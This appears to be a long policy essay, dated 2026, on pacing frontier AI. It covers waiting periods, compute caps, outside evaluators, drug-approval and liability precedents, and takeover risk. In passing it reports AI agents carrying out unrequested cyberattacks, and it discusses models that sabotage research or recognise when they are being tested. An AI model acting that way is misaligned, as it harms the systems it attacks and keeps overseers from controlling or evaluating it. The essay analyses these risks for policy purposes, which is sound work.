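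Narayanan and Kapoor still favor some regulation, including transparency requirements, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. They call the choice between regulation and adoption a "false tradeoff", and point out that a 2000 US law helped online commerce by making electronic signatures valid. They also admit that spreading powerful models widely could make a superintelligence harder to control, and advise governments to be ready to change course.

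Narayanan and Kapoor think nuclear power is the right comparison for AI accidents, because a country that neglects safety mostly harms itself. This conflicts with Erdil and Besiroglu's analogy. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, countries could keep ordinary safety rules without a treaty, and the main danger would be choosing bad rules. If AI is closer to nuclear weapons, countries have much stronger reasons to evade limits.

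*AI Is Not Normal Technology* (2026) argues that a technology can have gradual effects at first and still not be normal. It nevertheless accepts that Narayanan and Kapoor's policy conclusions may be correct, for nearly the opposite reason: if AI is exceptionally powerful, it would be too dangerous for the West to slow its defenses while its adversaries improve their weapons. Advocates of slowing AI can reply that resilience takes time to build, and that a delay provides that time. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that brief restrictions on access could help defenders prepare, and admit that the US government has done little to build resilience so far.

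### The facts in dispute

Much of the disagreement depends on questions that evidence could answer:

- **How much does AI raise output?** In their 2026 essay, Kapoor and Narayanan could still point to average GDP growth and unemployment below 5 percent. A lasting rise in growth to 10 percent or more would make the tenfold argument much more credible.
- **What do followers do when leaders stop?** If they catch up and then advance just as fast, restricting the leaders gains only months. If they depend on the leaders' models and discoveries, it gains more.
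- **How long will dangerous systems require scarce chips?** Once a small, ordinary data center can train one, any limit on training will need far more intrusive surveillance.
- **Does a more capable model help attackers or defenders more?** The answer may be different for software and biology, and may change during the months when defenders are still fixing old weaknesses.
- **Do safety rules reduce the number of competing developers?** Counting new companies on both sides of a compute threshold, before and after a rule takes effect, would be better evidence than the motives of the companies that asked for it.
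- **How often do governments lift restrictions that no longer make sense?** Answering this would take a count of restrictions that ended on time as well as the notorious ones that did not.

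## The case for slowing AI at chosen steps without stopping it

Pacing is a third position in this dispute, and several of its supporters would slow only particular steps, such as using new models to build better ones. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, thinks a pause would be a blunder because developers would later have to resume from a worse position. Under pacing, AI could advance quickly while security and institutions kept up, and more slowly when they fell behind. But he complains that nobody knows what pacing means in practice, so opponents attack measures that supporters don't want, and supporters promise benefits that might never arrive.

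IFP, a US think tank, suggests slowing AI development only under certain conditions. The government would specify which kinds of automated AI research pose severe risks and set a threshold for each. A company would lose nothing until it crossed a threshold, after which it would have incentives to move computing power and staff into safety or into spreading the use of existing AI.

### Why Amodei changed his mind

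The best-known case for pacing comes from Amodei (2026), who heads a company that would have to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he writes that a pause made little sense in 2023, when an open letter called for one, because researchers could have done little with the time. Models then could not act coherently in the world or carry out serious deception or cyberattacks. He compares studying their alignment risks to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can learn much more about what can go wrong from today's models, so he believes that even an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the danger. In the terms of Koh and Sanguanmoo's speed-limit model, people can now learn far more without scaling up further.

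Two events in 2026 persuaded Amodei that the time was also necessary. First, AI began advancing drastically faster around the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. Second, a large group of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for, and the main victim was the AI company Hugging Face. The damage was small, but Amodei fears that a more capable group that was just as badly misaligned could do catastrophic harm within 6 to 12 months.

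He proposed three steps, which need not happen strictly in order. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access so they could check its safety practices and whether it kept any promise to slow down. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law would otherwise prevent this. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance. Anthropic committed to the first step unilaterally.

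According to *Dario Is Right* (Grech, 2026), OpenAI's Sam Altman promised evaluators the same access within hours, and Elon Musk agreed. President Trump rejected the idea as a gift to China and called its premise a "sick conspiracy". That left the first step as the only one companies could take without the federal government.

### Five principles for a law

At the end of November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined legislation with five elements:

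1. Companies would assess the risks of each new frontier model when they begin training it or using it internally, and would publicly disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or organizations they license, would test the models. The government could block a release, a training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk.
3. Evaluators with employee-like access would work inside every frontier company.
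4. Companies would wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve later models.
5. The government would pace the frontier by blocking models that reach certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security.

Parekh (2026) points out in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* that the second and fifth elements together come close to a license to train. Amodei would let states pass stricter laws and would keep companies liable for harm they carelessly cause, even if they followed the rules.

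Amodei's proposed waiting period would limit how fast AI can speed up its own development by delaying a company's use of a new model for capabilities work. Under a 60-day rule, a company that finished a model on 1 January would have to keep using an older one for this work until early March. Amodei suggests an initial wait of 60 to 90 days, which an agency could lengthen substantially. Companies have used models for years for mundane parts of AI development, such as writing code to filter data. At the other extreme, a model might build its successor with no human intervention or understanding, which Amodei thinks no company should attempt. With a waiting period, regulators don't have to decide how much help from AI is too much.

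*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates the proposal's effect using the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. In that model, a 60-day wait delays superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The effect is modest because research continues with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Lifland, using the project's own modeling, estimates that a 60- to 90-day wait would delay AI able to do nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. The two estimates are not independent because they rely on the same group's modeling, but both are well short of the year or two that Amodei hopes for.

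Anthropic has adopted the 14-day version as an experiment, along with a delay in training its next model. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reported that the wait could get longer.

### Four ways to pace American companies

The AI Futures Project published the most detailed list of domestic measures in August 2026, a week after more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking for ways to pace AI. The group would normally start with the simplest measure and move on to ones that work better but are harder to run, choosing only one of the two middle options.

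| Mechanism | What checkers measure | Suggested limit | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | Share of compute serving outside customers | 100 percent | Auditors with access to the company |
| Compute shares | Shares serving customers and going to published safety research | At least 70 percent and 25 percent | Auditors with access to the company |
| Older models only | Age of the models that help with AI research | At least 9 months since training | Auditors who can see what the models are doing |
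| Risk ceiling | Estimated risk of existential catastrophe | For example, 1 percent per company per month | Several outside risk assessors |

During a pause, companies could still sell the models they already have, but any computing power their customers did not use would sit idle. They could also stockpile data for later training, and engineers could still find cheaper ways to run models, so the group treats the pause as a stopgap.

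The compute shares would leave 5 percent for improving capabilities. A company might try to evade this limit by having a customer generate training data on its behalf, so it would have to agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on customers' data. Safety research is harder to police, because much of it also improves capabilities. The group would make companies publish the code and results of their safety research, so a company that used its safety share for capabilities would pay the whole cost and give its competitors the benefits. But companies might then avoid testing safety methods on their production systems for fear of revealing secrets. The group would therefore start with a safety share of about 5 percent and raise it once the publication rules worked.

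In November, Larsen and Dean (2026) offered a simpler version in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, with regular audited reports on how companies use their compute and a 15 percent cap on capabilities research. They estimate that a cap starting in January 2027 would delay by a year the rapid acceleration they expect from automated AI research. They think a year is probably too little to prevent an AI takeover, and would use it to put a more durable policy in place.

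A government might get most of the safety benefit of a slowdown without slowing AI at all, according to an economic model. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) compares taking compute for safety research from customers with taking it from capabilities research. Taking it from customers doesn't change when new capabilities arrive. If catastrophe has a 75 percent chance at full speed, doing this early cuts the chance to 51 percent in Gan's baseline, within one percentage point of the best rule tested that also cuts capabilities research. The result depends on assumptions about how well safety research works. The model also limits how long a regulator can delay any capability, so it is a poor guide to a slowdown of many years.

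Requiring companies to use older models for AI research would be a much longer version of Amodei's wait. It would delay when a model could sabotage research or shape its successor to share its goals. The public would also usually see a model before its developer could use it to speed up research. People who doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself might accept the rule, because it would have little downside if they are right. However, auditors would have to decide what counts as AI research, and a reader of the AI Futures Project post objected that it is also hard to say when a model's training has ended.

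*Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) favors combining the rule about older models with a compute cap if politically feasible, since the cap slows research immediately and the rule has more effect later. Both would need audited accounts of compute, because a company could otherwise break either one on machines that nobody was monitoring (Lifland, 2026, *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*).

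The risk ceiling is the most ambitious of the four. In the AI Futures Project's illustration, AI would take 1.5 years at full speed to go from automating all coding to outperforming top experts at virtually everything, with a 75 percent chance of irreversible AI takeover. The project guesses that regulation could reduce this chance to about 40 percent while keeping the United States ahead of China, and converts that figure into a ceiling of roughly 1 percent a month for each of three companies. At that rate, their combined risk would reach 40 percent in about 17 months and 60 percent in 30 months, so regulators would have to lower the ceiling as they lengthened the slowdown.

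A ceiling would reward companies for choosing safer but less efficient designs, which a compute cap does not. Amodei prefers capability thresholds to compute caps because thresholds reward making models safer. A ceiling would also depend on the judgment of assessors, whom companies would try to sway, and a hostile government could use it to punish a company it disliked. In August the group thought a ceiling was its best guess at the ideal system, but the group has since come to favor compute caps for now.

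### Too little time, or too much lost ground

Critics who want AI to stop find all this too weak. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) says he had compared Amodei's first essay to slowing a car from 90 to 50 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. After reading about the 14-day wait, he thought 85 km/h would have been more accurate. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) says Amodei has to believe that good management and moderate caution can make the risk acceptable, and that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it. Critics have another reason for doubt in Anthropic's own pace. In November, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported that the company was developing its systems twice as quickly as the year before.

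Even strict domestic rules could gain only limited time. The AI Futures Project puts the US lead over China at about 4 to 8 months, but estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if American companies halted, because China relies heavily on their models and algorithms. If making AI safe takes many years, as Lifland believes, slowing domestic development is useful mainly as preparation for an international agreement. The Toda Peace Institute's *the limits of a coalition of democracies* makes a similar objection to Amodei's second step and calls for a United Nations process on verification before the next major leap in capability.

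Others, including Trump, make the opposite complaint, that pacing would give away the American lead. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, replies that the important lead is in computing power, and that the United States has about nine times as much as China. As AI takes over more research, extra compute means more AI researchers and more experiments, so a country with more compute could slow down and later advance faster than its rival. The argument is weaker if China pools its compute while American companies keep theirs separate, or if export controls fail.

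The AI Futures Project adds that American companies cannot yet protect their models from foreign governments. Racing might therefore give China the same capabilities soon afterwards, while slowing down would leave less to steal and more time to improve security. If Chinese dominance seemed imminent, the United States could speed up again. But American officials would have to notice in time, and they might not if China kept its best models secret.

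### Bank supervisors and aircraft certification

Amodei's precedent for embedded evaluators is banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that these supervisors are there only because the government requires it and threatens heavy fines. He thinks voluntary evaluators would be closer to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before the energy company collapsed. He also doubts they could stay independent, because Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, and an evaluator doing similar work at the next desk for a fifth of the pay would eventually apply for one.

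In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) makes the same case against METR, the nonprofit evaluator Amodei had named as an example. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit, that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has.

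In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access, and said evaluators should hold no equity in the companies they evaluate. That access had its first test in November, when METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on how much AI was speeding up research at the company. The assessment states its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Bank supervisors also keep much of what banks reveal confidential, but they can take secret evidence to an authority with the power to act on it, and METR has no such authority to turn to.

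It is unclear how quickly the United States could require AI companies to pace development. The AI Futures Project thinks the government could already do so with little preparation. One of its readers replied that no existing statute mentions compute allocation, frontier training runs or capability limits, and guessed that a new law and its detailed rules would take four to six years. Another reader pointed out that Congress has passed emergency laws within days.

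In a June 2026 essay, Dario Amodei called for mandatory outside tests of AI models above a compute threshold, modeled on the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and for government power to block unsafe releases (*Dario Amodei Proposes Sweeping AI Policy Framework Across Five Fronts*, 2026). The FAA's standard allows at most a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour. A 1 percent monthly risk of AI takeover would be roughly 14,000 times higher per hour, and the disaster would be far worse. Aviation engineers can support their figure with tests of parts and long records of flights. Nobody has comparable records for AI takeover, so an AI regulator that adopted a numerical limit would have to rely on expert guesses to enforce it.

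Certification also suits aircraft because an unapproved aircraft endangers few people while it stays on the ground, whereas an AI model can cause harm before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face incident happened well before outsiders usually test a model, so testing the finished version could not have caught it.

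## Do approval rules slow development, or only release?

An approval regime forbids an activity until an authority permits it. Aircraft certification and drug approval are examples. Drug approval offers better evidence on whether a rule about sales also slows development, because economists have studied it for more than fifty years.

### The 1962 drug law

A 1938 US law required companies to send the Food and Drug Administration evidence that a new drug was safe. If the agency did not object within 60 days, the company could usually start selling. In 1960 an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, the agency's reviewer, kept asking for more data until doctors abroad linked the drug to severe birth defects, which it caused in about 10,000 children worldwide. Her requests kept thalidomide out of American pharmacies. But the law hardly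 regulated experimental use of drugs, and the company had already supplied thalidomide for such use to more than 1,000 American doctors, who gave it to some 20,000 patients.

In 1962, Congress barred companies from selling a drug until the FDA approves it. Before then, they could sell it if the agency did not object. A company now has to prove that a drug is effective as well as safe, using well-controlled studies. It also needs the FDA's permission before testing the drug on people. Trials usually run in three stages, starting with a few dozen volunteers and ending with as many as several thousand patients. The agency also gained stronger powers to withdraw drugs. It reviewed more than 3,000 products from the years before the change and judged about 1,000 of them ineffective.

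The FDA's rules govern drug development as well as sales because the agency controls human trials, which take up much of the time and money a new drug requires. An AI law that copied only the FDA's control over sales would not cover the training or internal use of models.

Officials who run such a system have reasons to be slow. The thalidomide case fits Korzekwa's point about lopsided blame, because President Kennedy gave Kelsey a medal for holding the drug back. Doctors can often identify patients harmed by an approved drug, but hardly anyone can name those who died because a good drug came late.

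### Fewer new drugs

The classic attempt to measure the law's cost is the economist Sam Peltzman's *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973). Peltzman used data from before 1962 to fit an equation that predicted the number of new drugs from the size of the market for them. The equation predicted that without the new law, new drugs would have kept appearing at about the old rate. Companies introduced an average of about 41 a year from 1951 to 1962, but only about 16 a year from 1963 to 1970. Peltzman attributed essentially the whole drop to the law. He found little sign that the missing drugs were mostly useless, and estimated that the net loss to consumers was equivalent to a 5 to 10 percent tax on prescription drugs.

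Critics pointed out that the number of new drugs had started falling before 1962, perhaps because chemists had already made the easier discoveries. A simple count also gives a near copy of an existing drug the same weight as a breakthrough. Most importantly, Peltzman had no comparison country. In *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* (1978), Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas compared the United States with Britain, where regulation was lighter. Between the start and end of the 1960s, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. If Britain is a fair guide to what would have happened without the law, the American law roughly doubled the cost of each new drug, and something else caused the rest of the decline.

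Both studies count drugs that reached the market, so neither shows directly that scientists did less research. American drug companies kept raising their research budgets through the 1960s but got fewer drugs for the money. An AI law could have the same effect only if it made each new model more expensive to develop. Reviewing a finished model adds little to that cost unless the review leads to expensive changes or a refusal.

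### Medical devices and deliberate infection

Better evidence on development comes from medical devices, which the FDA sorts into three classes by risk. High-risk devices need full approval, most medium-risk ones only have to be similar enough to a device already on sale, and most low-risk ones need no review. The agency sometimes moves a type of device into a lower class. In *Regulating the Innovators*, the economist Parker Rogers compared device types that were moved down with similar types that stayed put. After a type moved down, companies developed more and better technology, measured largely by patents, and more firms entered the market. Small and inexperienced firms gained the most.

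Patents come well before sales, so this is fairly direct evidence that a rule on release can hold back invention. Rogers found no measurable rise in deaths and serious injuries from defective devices, and for some types the rate fell. He suggests companies took more care because lighter regulation left them more exposed to lawsuits. However, the FDA presumably chose devices it already considered safe enough for lighter rules, so the result is weak evidence about dangerous ones. A startup with one device may also depend on a quick sale far more than a frontier AI company with many paying customers.

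Ethics boards restrict research itself. Hospitals and universities use them to review experiments on people, including the challenge trials for COVID-19 vaccines described earlier. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, a retitled version of Korzekwa's essay, says such trials might have brought vaccines forward by more than a month. But the first one for a COVID-19 vaccine came after regulators had approved several vaccines tested in the ordinary way. Challenge trials were already rare before the pandemic. At least 60 were recorded worldwide between 1970 and 2018, while COVID-19 alone led to about 6,000 trials of treatments and vaccines.

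Ethics boards could stop an experiment before anyone had a product to sell, and their members had little to gain from its success. Korzekwa thinks similar boards are worth considering for AI. The nearest equivalent would be an independent board whose approval a company needed before starting a large training run or giving a new model access to its research systems. But an AI board would have to protect people who had never heard of the work, while an ethics board mainly protects the people who take part in an experiment.

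### Fitting drug approval to AI

Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, doubt that a simple copy of drug approval would suit frontier AI, partly because the product is hard to define. A pill's formula stays the same after approval, but developers keep updating their models, and other companies adapt them or connect them to new tools. A regulator would have to decide which of these changes create a new product that needs a new review.

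Lawmakers also disagree about what should trigger a review. The original FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, set the threshold at 10<sup>26</sup> operations of training compute, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. President Trump's June executive order relies on a classified test of a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, as Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* explains. Some state rules apply only to companies with large revenues. But a compute threshold catches fewer dangerous models as training becomes more efficient, a cyberattack test cannot detect help with biological weapons, and a revenue test misses a well-funded startup with no sales yet.

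Testing is a harder problem. If none of the 3,000 patients in a trial suffers a certain side effect, statisticians can be 95 percent confident that it affects fewer than about 1 patient in 1,000. In general, finding no cases in *n* trials puts the risk below roughly 3/*n*, so 10,000 tests of an AI model without a dangerous act would put the rate below about 3 in 10,000. A model that performs 10 million tasks a day could still commit up to 3,000 dangerous acts daily. The rule also holds only if the tests resemble real use, which is doubtful for a model that can tell when somebody is testing it. Carpenter and Ezell add that nobody can yet list all the ways AI might cause harm, let alone attach probabilities to them.

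In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei proposes requiring outside tests for only four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. Testing for these is more practical than testing whether a model is safe in general, but a model could pass all four tests and still cause some other kind of disaster.

The FDA has its own reviewers to judge test results, whereas several AI proposals would give that work to private organizations. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that government testing might be faster and more independent, since there are only about five frontier companies. It also warns that the strength of a review before release depends on whether CAISI, the AI testing center in the US Commerce Department, has enough people and tools to keep up with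 every new model. A short-staffed regulator might approve models with little scrutiny, or it might leave them waiting in a queue.

The remaining question is whether the rules cover use inside a company. Carpenter and Ezell observe that AI risks may spread from one place to another, whereas a drug usually harms only those who take it. That is an argument for checking a model before anyone uses it. In September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) joined a coalition asking the Senate for tests before both internal and external deployment, because recent incidents had involved unreleased models. *Certified Safe* (2024) argues for serious consideration of an approval regime that would cover only the largest projects and begin scrutiny even earlier, before training. It also calls for substantial preparation first, including three steps it considers urgent for anyone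 who wants effective approval rules within the next few years.

### Permission and disclosure in December 2026

American states have moved away from approval rules. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047, which would have barred companies from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. Partly because of that dispute, the next state bills focused on transparency (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that OpenAI once publicly supported licenses for powerful models, and says agreement has since been growing around published safety frameworks instead.

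California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 don't make AI companies wait for permission. The laws' main requirements, as summarized in The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), are to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. Illinois also requires annual independent audits from 2028, the first state to do so according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). In California, large developers must also regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, but they can keep using a model after reporting an alarming result.

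The EU AI Act goes further, though it doesn't require a license for frontier models. Its rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. Models already on the market when the rules began have until August 2027 to comply. Developers must assess and reduce serious risks from the most powerful models, which the Act presumes to include any trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. They must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross that threshold, which they can learn during training. The Commission can later order a dangerous model off the market. The Act's rules for high-risk uses such as hiring were due to apply in August 2026, but the EU has moved to postpone most of them to December 2027 and the rest to August 2028.

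Congress has not passed a comparable law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the mildest and would set no binding federal safety standards. Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model is released. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican, would set binding standards, send government evaluators into companies, and make developers liable for some unintended actions by their models.

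| Measure | Status | What developers must do | Permission or disclosure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 15 days | Disclosure |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 | Publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 72 hours | Disclosure |
| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | Meet similar duties, with annual audits from 2028 | Disclosure checked by auditors |
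| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Enforceable since August 2026 | Assess and reduce serious risks, and report incidents | Safety duties without prior permission |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Bill | Undergo independent evaluation | No license, but the government could block a model |
| MONITOR Act | Bill | Get approval before release | Permission |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Meet government standards and undergo tests before internal or external use | Binding standards, and the government could block a model |
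| Sanders bill | Bill | Never build superintelligence | Permanent ban |

The FRONTIER Act is closer to the 1938 drug law, which let a company go ahead unless the government objected in time. The MONITOR Act is closer to the 1962 law, which made companies wait for approval. The difference matters most when the regulator is overworked, because a late review lets a model through under the FRONTIER Act but holds it back under the MONITOR Act.

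Only the SAFE AI Act deals directly with the pace of development. As Hashim and colleagues explain, CAISI could require companies to set and keep to limits on how fast capabilities grow or on what goes into building frontier models. It could also require meaningful human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. Most of the measures would take 18 months to start, but the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt work almost immediately. The original FRONTIER Act (U.S. House of Representatives, *The FRONTIER Act*, 2026) also covered more than release, since it counted risks from developing or using a model as well as from deploying it. Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* notes that the government could have suspended development.

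Senator Bernie Sanders's bill would permanently ban artificial superintelligence, regardless of any safety test, and create a Cabinet-level department to police the industry, according to Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*. The ban targets development, but regulators would have to recognize superintelligence before anyone had built it. The bill's prospects also looked poor. A week before the bill's launch, Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, reported that Congress had no timetable for voting on it or on two other AI bills.

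In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating among lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might even make it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model. The draft seems inconsistent with the strong powers that Amodei called for in his essays.

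### Washington's unofficial license

Without any such law, the US government had meanwhile started deciding who could use new models. Trump's executive order of June 2 set up a voluntary system giving the government access to powerful models for up to 30 days before their release to trusted partners, and explicitly did not authorize mandatory licensing. Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to block foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic took both models offline. On June 26 the government let a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure companies use Mythos 5 again. The same day, OpenAI restricted access to its new GPT-5.6 Sol at the administration's request (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*). The administration approved a broad launch of GPT-5.6 on July 8.

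The Center for American Progress argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that these steps together amount to a license. OpenAI could technically have refused, but it had just seen what happened to Anthropic. The think tank accepts that a government may need to restrict a dangerous model, and objects mainly to secret rules that a president could use to reward friends and punish critics. The administration completed its framework in August without publishing it. In October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that it was still unclear which models the framework covered.

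GPT-5.6 waited 12 days for general release, while Amodei says drugs usually take seven to eight years to get through the regulatory process. Drug trials take years to run, which explains part of the difference, but GPT-5.6's short wait also supports Korzekwa's doubt that AI regulators would have the FDA's reasons for caution.

### Could a wait at the end slow the work before it?

Suppose a company finishes a model every six months, and each review takes 30 days. Customers get every model a month late, but new models still arrive every six months. The company loses a month's income from its newest model once, at the start, and research need not slow. A longer wait mainly widens the gap between what the company uses and what the public can see. According to *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing*, an earlier draft of the June order allowed reviews of up to 90 days, which is longer than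 a product cycle. Under that rule, a company might already have a better model in-house by the time it could sell the previous one.

A delayed release could even speed up research, because chips that are not serving customers can train new models or run experiments. This would not happen if the company needed the sales to pay for its chips, or if its investors lost confidence. Approval rules could slow development by discouraging companies from training models they expect regulators to block, but a 12-day wait followed by approval gives companies little reason to expect that.

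To find out, researchers would need the dates and sizes of training runs as well as release dates. If a rule affects only release, the gap between the end of training and the launch should grow while training runs start as often as before. If it slows development, we would expect companies to start runs later, make them smaller or cancel them. If the rule applies above a compute threshold, an unusual number of runs just below it would show that the rule had changed what companies trained, though they might also have found a way to get the same capability with less compute.

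Finding a comparison group is hard because the same few companies sell in California, New York and Europe. A company can launch a model late in Europe and train its successor on schedule in the United States. Companies also slow down for other reasons. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reported in November that Amodei might extend the delay if the company's progress on safety and security was not good enough by January. No release rule required the delay, but a study that only compared training dates before and after a new law could easily attribute it to the law.

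The events of June did not obviously slow development. In November, Anthropic was still reported to be building its systems twice as fast as a year earlier, although it might have moved faster without the restrictions. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have agreed in a nonbinding accord with the White House to hire outside safety auditors by December 31. This may produce better records, because auditors with access to training logs could measure how each later review affected the next run, if the companies let them publish the dates.

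## Can liability and insurance costs slow developers?

Liability, unlike an approval rule, lets the developer decide whether to go ahead, but makes it pay for some of the resulting harm. Injured people can already sue for damages without waiting for Congress to act.

Viscusi explains in *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer* that damages raise the cost of selling an unsafe product, which gives the company a reason to make it safer. If one product in 100,000 causes a $1 million injury and every victim wins full damages, each sale has an expected cost of $10. The company can reduce the danger, or it can raise the price and lose some customers. Insurance turns rare, large payments into a regular premium. But an insurer that cannot estimate the risk may charge far more than $10 a sale, or refuse coverage.

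Liability can drive a company out of a market when the expected liability per sale exceeds what any customer would pay. *When does product liability risk chill innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) shows this with a simple model. In dollar terms, a monopolist sells a product that costs nothing to make, and the most that each customer would pay is spread evenly from zero to $100. The most profitable price is $50, and half of the customers buy. If each sale adds $40 in expected liability, the most profitable price rises to $70 and only 30 percent buy. If each sale adds more than $100, the company would lose money at any price customers would pay, so it leaves the market.

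### Light aircraft

In 1963, California's Supreme Court held that a company could be liable for a defective product without proof of carelessness, and courts in other states soon agreed. According to *General Aviation* (2001), a study by the US Congress's audit agency, the GAO, claims and legal defense cost makers of small aircraft and their parts $24 million in 1976 and $210 million in 1986. American manufacturers shipped 18,000 small aircraft in 1978 but only 928 in 1994. By the end of 1986, Beech and Cessna had closed most of their production lines for single-engine piston planes. Piper also sought bankruptcy protection.

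In 1987 these three companies put their liability costs at $70,000 to $100,000 for each plane they built. That was a large sum compared with the average price of a new single-engine plane, about $112,000 in 1990, but falling sales had inflated it. Manufacturers were paying for accidents in planes sold years or decades earlier, and had fewer new planes to spread those costs over. Liability costs of $210 million would come to about $12,000 for each aircraft shipped in 1978, but more than $190,000 for each one shipped in 1988, when output was 94 percent lower.

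The industry also faced recessions in 1980, 1981–82 and 1990–91. Fuel and maintenance became more expensive, and Congress repealed a tax credit that had helped businesses buy planes. The thousands of aircraft sold in the 1970s could fly for 30 years or more, so buyers had plenty of cheap used ones. Experts told GAO that people were losing interest in flying as a hobby.

The General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994 barred lawsuits against manufacturers over accidents more than 18 years after they delivered the plane or part. Shipments tripled to 2,816 by 2000, and Cessna started making single-engine planes again. One large manufacturer said it was defending about 80 lawsuits, down from around 900 in the early 1980s. Six experts consulted by GAO, including one from the manufacturers' association, rated the law as the main reason for the recovery in manufacturing. A strong economy and a new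 system of shared ownership of business jets also helped.

Still, output in 2000 was only 16 percent of the 1978 figure, and prices had kept rising. Liability may have caused only part of the collapse. Lawsuits over newer planes, which the law still allowed, may also have been holding the industry back, or customers may have gone elsewhere.

In *Strict Product Liability and Safety*, Nelson and Drews (2008) blame liability for a 90 percent fall in sales of new planes and argue that it made flying more dangerous. Owners kept their old planes, which Nelson and Drews estimate raised the accident rate by 25 to 35 percent from 1981 to 2000. Others turned to homebuilt planes, which crash more often. Accident rates fell overall in this period, but Nelson and Drews argue that they would have fallen further without the effects of liability. Lawsuits might similarly push AI users from a company's model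 to an open one that nobody is responsible for.

### Childhood vaccines

Vaccine manufacturers left their market even though they seldom lost in court. The National Research Council's *Vaccine Supply and Innovation* (1985) found that rulings against them over defective vaccines were very rare. But a federal appeals court had twice upheld awards to people who caught polio, apparently from a correctly made vaccine whose package carried a warning. Companies could no longer be sure that careful manufacturing and a printed warning would protect them.

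Many parents blamed DTP, a combined vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough, for their children's disabilities. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth LLC* (2011), DTP manufacturers faced only nine suits between 1978 and 1981, but more than 200 a year by the mid-1980s. Two of the three American manufacturers withdrew. The third, Lederle, estimated its potential liability at 200 times its annual sales, and when it had production problems in 1984, the country ran short of the vaccine.

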